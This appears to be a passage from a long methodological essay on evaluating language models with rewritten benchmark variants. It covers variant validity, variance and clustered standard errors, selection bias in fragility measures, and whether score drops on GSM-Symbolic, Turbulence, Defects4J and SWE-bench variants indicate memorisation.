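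The variant is still a fair test. Someone who needs to count subsets of size 90 needs a program that finishes, and a good programmer would notice that this method is too slow. The failure shows that the model didn't account for its method's running time, and a single fixed task with p = 90 would have shown the same thing. It doesn't show that the model has a correct method for counting small subsets but not large ones.

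An evaluator can distinguish these explanations without running the model again, by changing the 10 to 90 in the program the model wrote for p = 10 and running the tests for p = 90. If the program runs out of memory, the model had no better method. If it passes, the model had a good method for small values and failed to use it for large ones, which would be a real inconsistency.

Equivalent variants can also differ in difficulty. Renaming the variable `total` to `uoWIfiQc` doesn't change what the program does, but it removes a clue to what the variable is for. A lower score on the renamed version shows that the model benefits from clear names, as people presumably do. To call this a weakness of the model in particular, researchers would have to show that the same renaming hurts people's performance less.

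### Larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*

The best-known dispute about whether variants are as hard as the originals concerns mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally scored lower on the variants than on the originals, which the paper presented as evidence that the models were not genuinely reasoning.

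One template, reproduced by Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, is about a cook who peels N1 shrimps a minute and sautés N2 shrimps in T minutes. The question is how long it takes to peel and sauté a given total, which must be divisible by both N1 and N2. The answer is

total / N1 + (total / N2) × T

With N1 = 6, N2 = 30, T = 10 and a total of 90, the answer is 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes. Changing these values to 12, 45, 17 and 180 makes it 15 + 4 × 17 = 83 minutes. The steps are the same, but 4 × 17 is slightly harder to calculate than 3 × 10, and the models had to do the calculation themselves.

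Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the variants were larger on the whole than those in the originals. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers at or below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. The original researchers had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

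To measure the effect on the scores, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

γ = log n₁ + log n₂ + … + log nₖ

An extra digit in any number raises γ by about 1. The first shrimp question has a γ of 5.2 and the second has 6.2. They re-ran 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change on the variants for only eight. When they estimated the effects of γ and of being a variant together in one statistical model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of those eight.

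This doesn't prove that number size caused the entire drop for those four, because another effect could be real but too small to detect. For the other four, number size didn't fully explain the drop. The models were also old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the objection applies whichever models are tested, because the original comparison changed the difficulty of the arithmetic as well as the wording of the questions.

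How much this matters depends on the claim being made. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning, which seems right if the claim is that a model can't work out the steps. If the claim is only that a model's GSM8K score overstates how well it solves word problems with larger numbers, arithmetic is part of the task and the mistakes should count.

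Number size should matter less in coding tasks. When Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a Python function instead of calculating the answer, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. A program for indices 100 to 200 is about as easy to write as one for 3 to 5. In Turbulence, the difficulty is more likely to change with equal or adjacent bounds, spaces in place of letters, or sizes that make a simple method too slow.

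### How to check variants, and what it costs

Human solvers can find unclear questions and estimate difficulty, but they need a lot of time. At five minutes per question, one person would need 500 hours to solve the 6,000 variants in Turbulence. Solving five variants per template would take 25 hours, and the evaluator could choose those most likely to cause problems, such as variants with the smallest, largest and adjacent values. The solvers' success rates would also show whether people find these variants harder than ordinary ones. These rates are only a rough guide to how hard a variant is for a model, because people and models may struggle with different questions.

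Writing a second reference solution takes less work. A programmer who hasn't seen the first one writes it from the question alone, and a computer compares the two solutions' outputs for every variant on many random inputs. Turbulence would need 60 short programs. The comparison would catch most slips in either solution, but not a misunderstanding that both programmers share.

For rewritten code, evaluators can check either the rewriting rule or each result. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a system that tests each automatically generated rule on programs with known behaviour and discards any rule that fails once. This takes little computing time, but a rule that passes may still fail on code unlike the test programs. *Auto-SPT* (2025) instead runs an equivalence checker on every rewritten program, which covers each variant but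 is only as reliable as the checker. Hort and colleagues would like a shared library of rewrites proven correct, which would give the strongest guarantee but take the most work.

Mahmud and colleagues could have tested each finished variant with a modest amount of extra computation. Half of their 17,280 agent runs used variants, so this would have taken at most 8,640 extra test runs and no extra work by the agents. To confirm that a task was still solvable, they could have applied the reference patch to the original project, made the same kinds of rewrites and checked that the task's tests passed.

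It is better for a person to inspect the variants that no model solves than to delete them all. Deleting them would remove many faulty variants, but also the hardest valid ones, and all the scores would rise.

Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to check because evaluators can only match the features they think of, and few would think of every relevant one. The *GSM-Symbolic* variants, for example, could have used numbers of the same length as the originals. Mondorf and colleagues tried to predict which variants of a template Llama-3.1-8B would get wrong. Measures based on the text of the question, such as how predictable it was to the model, were barely better than guessing. A measure of how far the model's answer departed from its correct answers to other variants worked much better, rating a failed variant as more difficult than a solved one in 74% to 80% of comparisons.

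That second measure isn't a fair way to match difficulty, because it depends on the answers of the model being tested. Mondorf and colleagues use it to search for hard variants, which produced drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. The variants in a family clearly differ in difficulty for a given model, but the search doesn't show whether the ones it finds would be harder for other models or people. Testing a model on originals and variants that are both new to it would compare their difficulty more directly.

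Matching also removes the unusual values that often reveal mistakes. Turbulence could keep these values and report one score for ordinary pairs of indices and another for pairs that are equal or adjacent. A reader could then see whether a model fails throughout the family or only where the question is odd.

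## How much of a difference between variants is chance?

A model can solve one variant and fail another even if both are valid and equally hard, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model writes a correct program for the even-integers task 90% of the time, whatever the indices. If an evaluator runs the model once on each of ten variants, the model will fail one on average. It might fail the variant about indices 3 to 5, but those indices would not be the cause.

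### Three sources of variation

The choice of questions adds more chance. An evaluator who had written other templates, or filled in other values, would have got a somewhat different score. Let p be the probability that the model solves a particular variant in one run. Three quantities then describe how results vary:

- τ² is the variance between families, measured on each family's average p. It is large if the model finds some templates much harder than others.
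- σ² is the variance of p between variants of the same family, averaged over the families. It is zero if the values or the wording make no difference.
- ν is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance between runs on one variant. It is zero if the model always solves or always fails each variant.

Suppose the benchmark has T families, with M variants per family and R runs per variant. Each of the T × M × R results equals the model's overall success rate plus three deviations, one for the family, one for the variant and one for the run. The score averages over T family deviations, TM variant deviations and TMR run deviations. Averaging independent deviations divides their variance by their number, so

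Var(score) ≈ τ²/T + σ²/(TM) + ν/(TMR)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The true value lies within about two standard errors of the score in 95% of cases. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, adding variants shrinks the last two, and adding families shrinks all three.

The result of a single run on one variant of one family has variance τ² + σ² + ν. This sum must equal μ(1 − μ), the variance of any pass-or-fail result with average success rate μ.

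METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that compares AI agents with people on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each mixed task was 50%, differences between tasks made up about two-thirds of the variance in its results, and differences between runs of the same task made up about one-third.

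An evaluator who runs each variant at least twice can estimate ν and σ² separately. For a variant with c correct programs in R runs, c(R − c)/(R(R − 1)) estimates the variance between runs, and the average of these estimates over all variants estimates ν. Chance adds ν/R, on average, to the variance of the variants' pass rates, so the evaluator subtracts ν/R from that variance to estimate σ².

In the made-up Turbulence example, model A had 5, 5, 4, 3 and 0 correct runs on the five variants, which gives ν = 0.10 and σ² = 0.15. Model B had 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, which gives ν = 0.26 and an estimated σ² of −0.04. The estimate is negative because model B's pass rates differ less than chance alone would usually make them. Only model A's results are evidence that the choice of indices matters.

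### What 30,000 answers are worth

In the Turbulence study by Honarvar and colleagues, each model wrote 30,000 programs per temperature setting, for 60 families with 100 variants each and five runs per variant. If 80% of the programs were correct and all 30,000 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30,000), or 0.23 percentage points.

But if the family scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 (τ² = 0.0625), the first term of the formula alone gives a standard error of √(0.0625/60), or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 74% to 86%, and the 30,000 results give no more precision than about 150 independent ones would.

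A standard deviation of 0.25 across family scores is realistic. At temperature zero, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 60 families completely, failed 3 completely and averaged 84.3% accuracy. Even if its other 31 scores had been identical, the standard deviation would have been 0.22.

The table compares several designs, assuming σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.0575. These values bring the total variance to 0.16, the variance at an 80% success rate.

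| Families | Variants per family | Runs per variant | Total answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 600 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 5 | 30,000 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 5 | 300,000 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 10 | 5 | 30,000 | 1.1 |

An estimate of the model's overall success rate is twice as precise with 600 answers from 600 families as with 300,000 answers from 60 families. Variants are easy to generate, but those beyond the first few per family make the overall score almost no more precise.

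Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. If s is a single result, s̄ is the average and n is the number of results, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over families of [ Σ over the family's results of (s − s̄) ]² )

When every family has the same number of results, the standard error of the mean score is the standard deviation of the T family scores divided by √T. The evaluator can calculate it from one score per family, without first estimating τ², σ² and ν, because the spread of those scores already includes chance variation from the variants and the runs.

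Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for clustering raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, which makes its clusters much like families of equivalent variants. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. RACE-H, another reading test, has only about three questions per passage, and its standard error rose by 10%. In the Turbulence illustration, the standard error grows fourteenfold because each family contributes 500 results.

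*evalci* (2026) notes that these methods are decades old and presents a Python library that applies them to tables of benchmark results. It also warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Many variants or many runs?

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs per family can spend them on many variants or on repeated attempts at a few. If the aim is to estimate the family's average, it is best to use a new variant for every run. Mahmud and colleagues proved this in August 2026. With B runs in total and K runs on each variant, there are B/K variants, and the variance of the estimate is

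(K × σ² + ν) / B

This grows with K unless σ² is zero, so K = 1 is the best choice. With 20 runs and the values of σ² and ν from the illustration, the standard error for the family is 7.0 points if 20 variants are run once each and 11.3 points if four variants are run five times each. Using one run per variant introduces no bias, because a single run is an unbiased, though noisy, measurement of that variant's success probability.

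The proof includes only the cost of runs. If a person has to check each variant, it may be worth running each one a few times. When making and checking a variant costs C times as much as a run, the most precise design for a given budget has about √(C × ν/σ²) runs per variant, or roughly four in the illustration if C is 10.

Repeated runs are essential for the original task, because it has only one version, and for finding out whether variants differ at all. With one run per variant, a model that solves every variant 90% of the time produces the same kind of results as one that always solves 90 of 100 variants and never solves the other ten.

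Identifying which variants are hard for a model also takes repeated runs. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on 95 easy variants and 10% of the time on five hard ones. After one run on each, the evaluator can expect about 14 failures, nine or ten of them by chance on easy variants. Ten more runs on each failed variant would separate the two groups almost perfectly, since an easy variant has only a 0.2% chance of five or fewer successes. The first run should not count towards the new pass rate, because the evaluator picked these variants for having failed it.

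Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Mahmud and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each task in each configuration of agent software and model. With 20 runs on the original task and 20 on variants, they could distinguish a change from zero only if it was at least roughly 25 points. Even when an agent solved a task in all 40 runs, the interval extended 16 points in either direction.

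Only 14 of these 432 intervals excluded zero. If the rewrites had no effect, intervals with exactly 95% coverage would exclude zero about 22 times by chance. Coverage is probably higher than 95% for tasks an agent nearly always solves, but most of the 14 could still be due to chance. Success fell in 144 cases and rose in 79, which is better evidence of a small overall effect.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise between runs, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. Suppose a model's probabilities of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions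 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

GPT-4o's extra fully solved families at temperature zero in Turbulence are probably an example of this.

### These families or new ones?

The right standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. In the Turbulence illustration, it could be any of the following:

| What the score should predict | Terms that count | Standard error, in points |
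|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same 6,000 variants | ν | 0.14 |
| New variants of the same 60 families | σ² and ν | 0.29 |
| New families of the same kind | τ², σ² and ν | 3.2 |

The simple figure of 0.23 points, which treats all answers as independent, isn't right for any of these purposes.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A researcher tests people on a few words and draws conclusions about language in general, but the result may be due to those particular words. Długosz and colleagues argue that researchers studying language models often make the same mistake with benchmark questions.

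Mahmud and colleagues state that their intervals apply only to the 54 tasks they used. Their finding that the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations therefore doesn't show that it would be significant for new tasks. The largest drop, for example, would have been about 2.5 points instead of 6.7 without the three tasks that caused most of it.

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen "super-population". This assumption is useful but false for Turbulence, because researchers wrote its templates instead of drawing them at random. A standard error of 3.2 points accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for any systematic difference between the questions people choose to write and those an evaluation is meant to represent.

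Comparisons between two models are more precise than the separate scores suggest, because both models answer the same questions. If their family scores have a correlation of r and each average has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is

SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. With that correlation and a standard error of 3.2 points for each model, the standard error of the difference between two models is 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 if they had answered different questions. For an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Sixty families would therefore reliably reveal only gaps of about 6.6 points or more,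 however many variants each family contains.

In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between models takes 969 independent questions. The example's stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the calculation, so about 730 questions would be enough, which is still far more than 60.

The same pairing helps when an evaluator compares originals with variants. If a family is hard in both versions, its difficulty cancels out of the difference. The remaining variation comes from differences among families in the size of the drop and from noise in the original and variant scores.

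### When chance looks like fragility

Some measures indicate fragility even when rewriting a task has no effect on the model's performance. The table shows the results three of them would give for a model with the same success rate on every version of every task.

| True success rate on every run | Two runs disagree | Fails at least one of ten variants | Variants failed after a solved original |
|---|---|---|---|
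| 99% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 18% | 65% | 10% |
| 70% | 42% | 97% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

If a model solves a task and each of its variants with probability p, two independent runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), or 18% for p = 0.9. At the same p, a model that has to pass all ten variants to count as robust does so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If an evaluator keeps only the originals the model solved in one run, the original score is 100% by construction, but the model still fails 10% of the variants. The evaluator could mistake this 10-point drop for an effect of the variants.

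When tasks differ in difficulty, this kind of selection produces an apparent drop of ν/μ, where ν is the variance between runs and μ is the average success rate. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and solves the rest 50% of the time. Of the originals it solves in a single run, two-thirds are tasks it always solves and one-third are tasks it solves half the time. If the rewrites have no effect, the model will solve 83% of the variants of these originals, an apparent drop of 17 points.

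Several published measures have these weaknesses. The inconsistency rate in MuCoCo, by Chua and colleagues, doesn't subtract the rate at which a model disagrees with itself on the same question. In MuCoCo's results, 8.2% of pairs have one right and one wrong answer. Chance alone would produce all of these pairs if ν were 0.041, which is only about a fifth of the total variance at the models' average accuracy of 69%. The true ν may be much lower, especially if the models gave nearly the same answer each time.

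The pairs also come from only about 2,300 original tasks, so one unlucky answer to an original can create several inconsistent pairs. Asking every original question twice would give a baseline rate of chance inconsistency to subtract. The difference in accuracy is a safer measure than the inconsistency rate, because chance disagreements go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

Turbulence counts a family as a perfect success only if all 500 programs for it are correct. A model that succeeds on 99% of independent runs would achieve this less than 1% of the time. The standard is reasonable for someone who needs near-perfect reliability, but missing it is not evidence that the values in the question affect whether the model succeeds.

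Turbulence's category of inconsistent generalisation is less likely to arise by chance, because it requires five failures on the same variant. If a model has an 80% success rate on each of 100 variants, chance alone produces five failures on at least one variant in 3% of families. At a 70% success rate this rises to 22%, and at 50% to 96%. The category is fairly good evidence of a real gap in families the model usually solves, but very weak evidence in families where it succeeds half the time. These figures assume independent runs, so they don't apply at temperature zero.

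The largest of many noisy results is usually too high. This bias affects the 70% drop that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported. It also affects Wang and colleagues' scores for the best wording of each task, where it favours the model.

Mahmud and colleagues selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, then measured a new baseline by running every agent 20 more times on the originals. With mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, the four models succeeded in an average of 89.1% of these runs and scored 1.3 points lower on the variants. If the researchers had counted every original as solved, the drop would have looked like 12.3 points.

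Drăgoi's thesis and the security-puzzle study by Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues also used repeated runs on the originals. These designs don't bias the averages towards fragility, though the averages can still be imprecise.

### The statistics of *GSM-Symbolic*

The dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* shows how much the choice of statistical test can matter. The study grouped its variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. The researchers tested whether the 50 set scores differed from the score on the originals, which they treated as an exact number. They found a statistically significant difference for the overwhelming majority of models.

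The original score comes from only 100 questions. At 80% accuracy, its standard error is 4 points if the questions are a random sample. Suppose scores on the 50 generated sets average 78%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average then has an apparent standard error of 0.4 points, so the two-point drop looks like almost five standard errors. Including the uncertainty in the original score reduces the drop to about half a standard error. Generating another 50 sets would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the single set of original questions.

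Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They compared each model's two accuracies with a test that allows for uncertainty in both. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants, one significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The *GSM-Symbolic* researchers later acknowledged that their results would not be significant under a two-sample test, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main focus.

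The first re-analysis probably requires too much evidence, because it doesn't account for the templates that originals and variants share. Długosz and colleagues did so with a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates the effect of being a variant separately. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of templates with replacement, so the uncertainty reflects the choice of templates. This analysis found significant changes for 8 of 20 models. If there were no real effects, testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight.

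*GSM-Symbolic* also presented the spread of scores across the 50 sets as a sign of weak reasoning. Llama3-8B's scores ranged from about 69% to 81%, a span of 12 points. With 100 independent questions per set and a success rate of 75%, the standard deviation would be 4.3 points, and 50 sets would typically span about 19 points. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the observed range is narrower because every set uses the same 100 templates, so differences between families don't contribute to the spread. A range of 12 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points between sets. The missing variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 between families' success rates, which is larger than the 0.25 in the Turbulence illustration.

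Most models scored lower on the variants, and a pattern across models can be informative even if few individual results are significant. Ivanova and colleagues tested two groups of seven models, with one model from each developer's line so that close relatives weren't counted separately. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 4.7% of the time for the larger models and 7.8% of the time for the smaller ones. But all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to score higher on the originals, so adding models can't make up for having few questions.

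### Families of unequal size

Turbulence has the same number of variants for every template, but many benchmarks have some large families and some tasks with no variants. If each task counts equally, a family of 16 variants has 16 times the influence of a single task. Counting each family equally instead gives the single task as much influence as all 16 variants together, even though its result is noisier.

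As a compromise, Kwa and colleagues at METR weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, to reduce the influence of large families. A family's total weight is then n × 1/√n = √n, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

There is no weight that suits every benchmark. If the aim is to estimate the average over families as precisely as possible, and family size has nothing to do with difficulty, the best weight for a family with n variants and one run each is proportional to

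1 / (τ² + (σ² + ν)/n)

If families don't differ from each other, a family's weight should be proportional to its number of tasks, n, so that every task counts equally. Every family should count equally if the differences between families are much larger than those within them. With the values from the Turbulence illustration, a family of 16 should count about 2.3 times as much as a single task, which is less than METR's rule would give it. The split of variance between and within families may be different for METR's tasks, which can vary within a family in length as well as in their details.

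By March 2026, METR's collection had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. METR (2026) reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. To calculate a confidence interval, the researchers randomly sample families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs on those tasks. They repeat this many times and see how much the time horizon changes. The interval often runs from half the estimate to double it, and METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

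A few tasks can have a large effect on an estimate. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which the model did unusually well. Running those five tasks more times would not have reduced the estimate's dependence on them.

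## Does a drop on variants show that the model had memorised the original?

Researchers often attribute drops on variants to memorisation. Most coding benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include a task and its solution, a problem usually called contamination or data leakage. A memorised solution should help most when the task looks exactly as it did in training. By this reasoning, a drop in score on a rewritten version would show how much of the original score came from memorisation.

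Let M be the number of points that prior exposure adds to the score on the originals, and m the number it adds on the variants. Let h be the number of points that the rewrite costs a model that has never seen the tasks. Leaving chance aside,

drop = M − m + h

Inferring memorisation from a drop assumes that exposure didn't raise scores on the variants (m = 0) and that the variants are as hard as the originals (h = 0). If either assumption is wrong, the drop can mislead. A model that had memorised nothing could score 8 points lower because the variants were harder (M = 0, h = 8). The same drop could occur if exposure had added 20 points on the originals and 12 on the variants (M = 20, m = 12), and it would then be less than half of the inflation on the originals.

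### Other causes of a drop

A rewrite can preserve a program's behaviour and still give the model more to do. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, rewrote the output-prediction tasks in CruxEval. One of their rewrites replaces a number with a small calculation, such as 5 with 7 − 2. Another gives every variable a random three-letter name. For the seven models outside the StarCoder2 family, the results were:

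| Rewrite | Similarity to the original text (100 = identical) | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random variable names | 40.7 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Numbers replaced by calculations | 70.4 | 9.4 to 25.2 |

If the models had been reproducing memorised answers, the new names should have lowered scores more than the calculations did, because they change far more of the text. Instead, the calculations lowered scores much more, which suggests that the extra arithmetic was the problem. However, only 455 of the 800 programs contained a number to replace, and the published drops appear to compare the rewritten versions of those programs with all 800 originals. If programs with numbers in them are harder, the rewrite could be responsible for only part of the drop.

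A model may also fail on a variant because the code is unusual. A condition such as `i == 3 and (8 > 6 or 8 < 6)` takes almost no extra calculation, but programmers rarely write one like it, so a model could get the variant wrong even if it had not memorised the original.

Guan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on CruxEval 20 times over to make it memorise the benchmark. Its score on the originals roughly tripled. The training made almost no difference on a version that combined new loops, calculations and random names, though it helped somewhat on other combinations. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models deliberately trained on leaked programming problems, whose scores were not inflated on rewritten ones.

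Memorisation can cause a drop on variants, but inferring memorisation from a drop requires evidence that the rewrite would not have lowered the score of a model that had never seen the task.

### Repairing old and new Java bugs

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence by comparing an old benchmark with a newer one. The older, Defects4J, is a widely used collection of bugs from Java projects whose fixes have been public for years. The newer, GitBug-Java, contains bugs from January to October 2023. In both, the model received one faulty function, a failing test and the error message, and had to repair the function.

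The researchers built a tool called CodeCocoon to rewrite the functions. It applies nine changes that human judges in an earlier study had rated as natural, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or replacing the name `total` with `result`. Any drop is therefore less likely to be due to strange-looking code. Each model had ten attempts at each version of a bug. Closed models could propose five patches per attempt and open models one, and an attempt succeeded if any patch passed all the tests.

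On Defects4J, all seven models did worse on the rewritten functions:

| Model | Bugs included | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
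| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |

These drops are too large, because each row includes only bugs that the model repaired at least once in their original form. Suppose StarCoder2 had a 6.1% chance of repairing each bug in either version. Among bugs with at least one success in ten attempts, its average on the originals would be

0.061 / (1 − 0.939¹⁰) ≈ 13.1%

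The filter alone would then produce a drop of 7.0 points, nearly all of the 7.8 that the researchers observed.

The bias is smaller for models that repaired most bugs reliably. *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (de Koning, 2025), an earlier report of the same study, used a fairer filter. It removed a bug only if each of the three closed models had either always or never repaired it, in both versions. On the remaining 401 bugs, the drops were 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.1 for Claude. The two reports average over different numbers of bugs, but their totals can be compared. GPT-4o lost 14 repairs with the later filter (4.0% of 349) and 10 with the earlier one (2.5% of 401). The filter therefore seems to account for a little under a third of GPT-4o's drop, and the rest is still unexplained.

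On GitBug-Java, De Koning and colleagues tested only the three closed models. Claude's success rate rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7. None of these changes was statistically significant. Memorisation would explain why two of the models' success rates fell only on the old bugs, but GPT-4o-mini's fell more on the new ones. The averages come from only 37, 17 and 15 bugs. With 15 bugs, a single bug going from always repaired to never repaired lowers the average by 6.7 points.

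The newer bugs may not have been new to the models either. De Koning and colleagues write in their introduction that the GitBug-Java bugs came after the models' training cutoffs. But they later give those cutoffs as October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and about November 2023 for Claude, and the last bugs date from October 2023. Any of the three models could have been trained on the fixes, which are in the projects' public histories. Their training data probably contained fewer copies of these fixes than of the Defects4J ones, which papers and blog posts have discussed for years. GitBug-Java is therefore a sample of less exposed bugs, and it can't show how a model performs on bugs that were absent from its training data.

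### How predictable was the original text?

De Koning and colleagues also measured how familiar the original code was to the four open models. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The negative log-likelihood of a token is

NLL(xᵢ) = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has an NLL of 2.30. The average over a file is low if the model found the file easy to predict, as it would if it had memorised the text.

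For each model, the researchers took the half of the bugs with the lowest NLL and calculated the rank correlation between NLL and the change in success. A positive correlation means that success fell more on more familiar code. The correlation was 0.30 for Gemma, 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2. StarCoder2's wasn't statistically significant, and the p-values for Llama and Mistral were just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In the earlier report, which used a somewhat different set of bugs for each model, de Koning found a significant correlation only for Gemma. Even for Gemma, a correlation of 0.30 means that familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks.

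A low NLL is also only indirect evidence of memorisation, as De Koning and colleagues acknowledge. Simple, conventional code is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Most Java programmers could guess much of what follows `for (int i = 0; i <`. If models also repair simple code more often, their scores on it can fall further when someone rewrites it, so a low NLL would correlate with a larger drop even without memorisation. The researchers did find the largest drops on the easiest bugs.

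They also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the file containing the bug, not the fix. A model could have memorised an old version of the file without the fix ever being in its training data.

For three of the four models, the drop grew again among the least familiar fifth of the bugs, where memory of the original is an unlikely cause. De Koning and colleagues suggest that a model's output is easily disturbed when its confidence is already low, which would make h larger for unfamiliar code.

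One case in de Koning's thesis is more persuasive than the correlations. A function in the Apache Commons Lang library gets stuck on a quotation mark because it never moves on to the next character, and the fix is a single line that moves it forward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests in seven of ten attempts on the original and in none on the rewritten version. Claude named the wrong root cause in all ten attempts on the original, but in six of them it also advanced the position in the right place, without explaining why.

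That line most likely came from memory, although a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its code. De Koning chose this bug from the ten on which Claude did significantly worse after the rewrite, so the case shows that memorised fixes can inflate a score but not how often they do.

### Renaming a whole repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, first testing whether the models remembered the tasks. Human experts gave each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue report, then revealed more of it step by step. The model had no access to the project, its tests or the correct patch. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced details that were not in the prompt, such as which file needed changing. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

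The researchers then built SchrodingerRepo, which rewrites a task at four levels:

1. A language model rewords the issue report, and a second model checks that nothing important is missing.
2. A translation layer renames the project's files, modules, functions and variables. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, the Django class `QuerySet` appears everywhere as `LedgerSuite`. The layer converts the agent's commands back to the real names before they run.
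3. The functions and classes within a file appear in a different order.
4. An agent rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same and still contains the bug.

To limit costs, levels 3 and 4 change only the files or code that the reference patch involves. The scores are averages over three random versions of each task.

| Model | Original | All four levels | Drop, in points | Drop from renaming alone |
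|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested |

Renaming had by far the largest effect of any single level. Scores fell by at most 3.4 points with the new order, 2.8 with the rewritten code and 2.0 with the reworded report. Gemini's larger drop isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. It would have been more useful to compare tasks that a model recalled with tasks that it didn't. If memorisation caused the drop, it should be concentrated in the recalled tasks.

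The names may matter for a reason other than memory. CodeCocoon replaces names with synonyms, and renaming alone rarely did much harm in De Koning and colleagues' experiment. But `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software and hides that the class deals with database queries. An agent that has to find the right file among hundreds loses useful information, whether or not it has seen the project before, and this would increase h.

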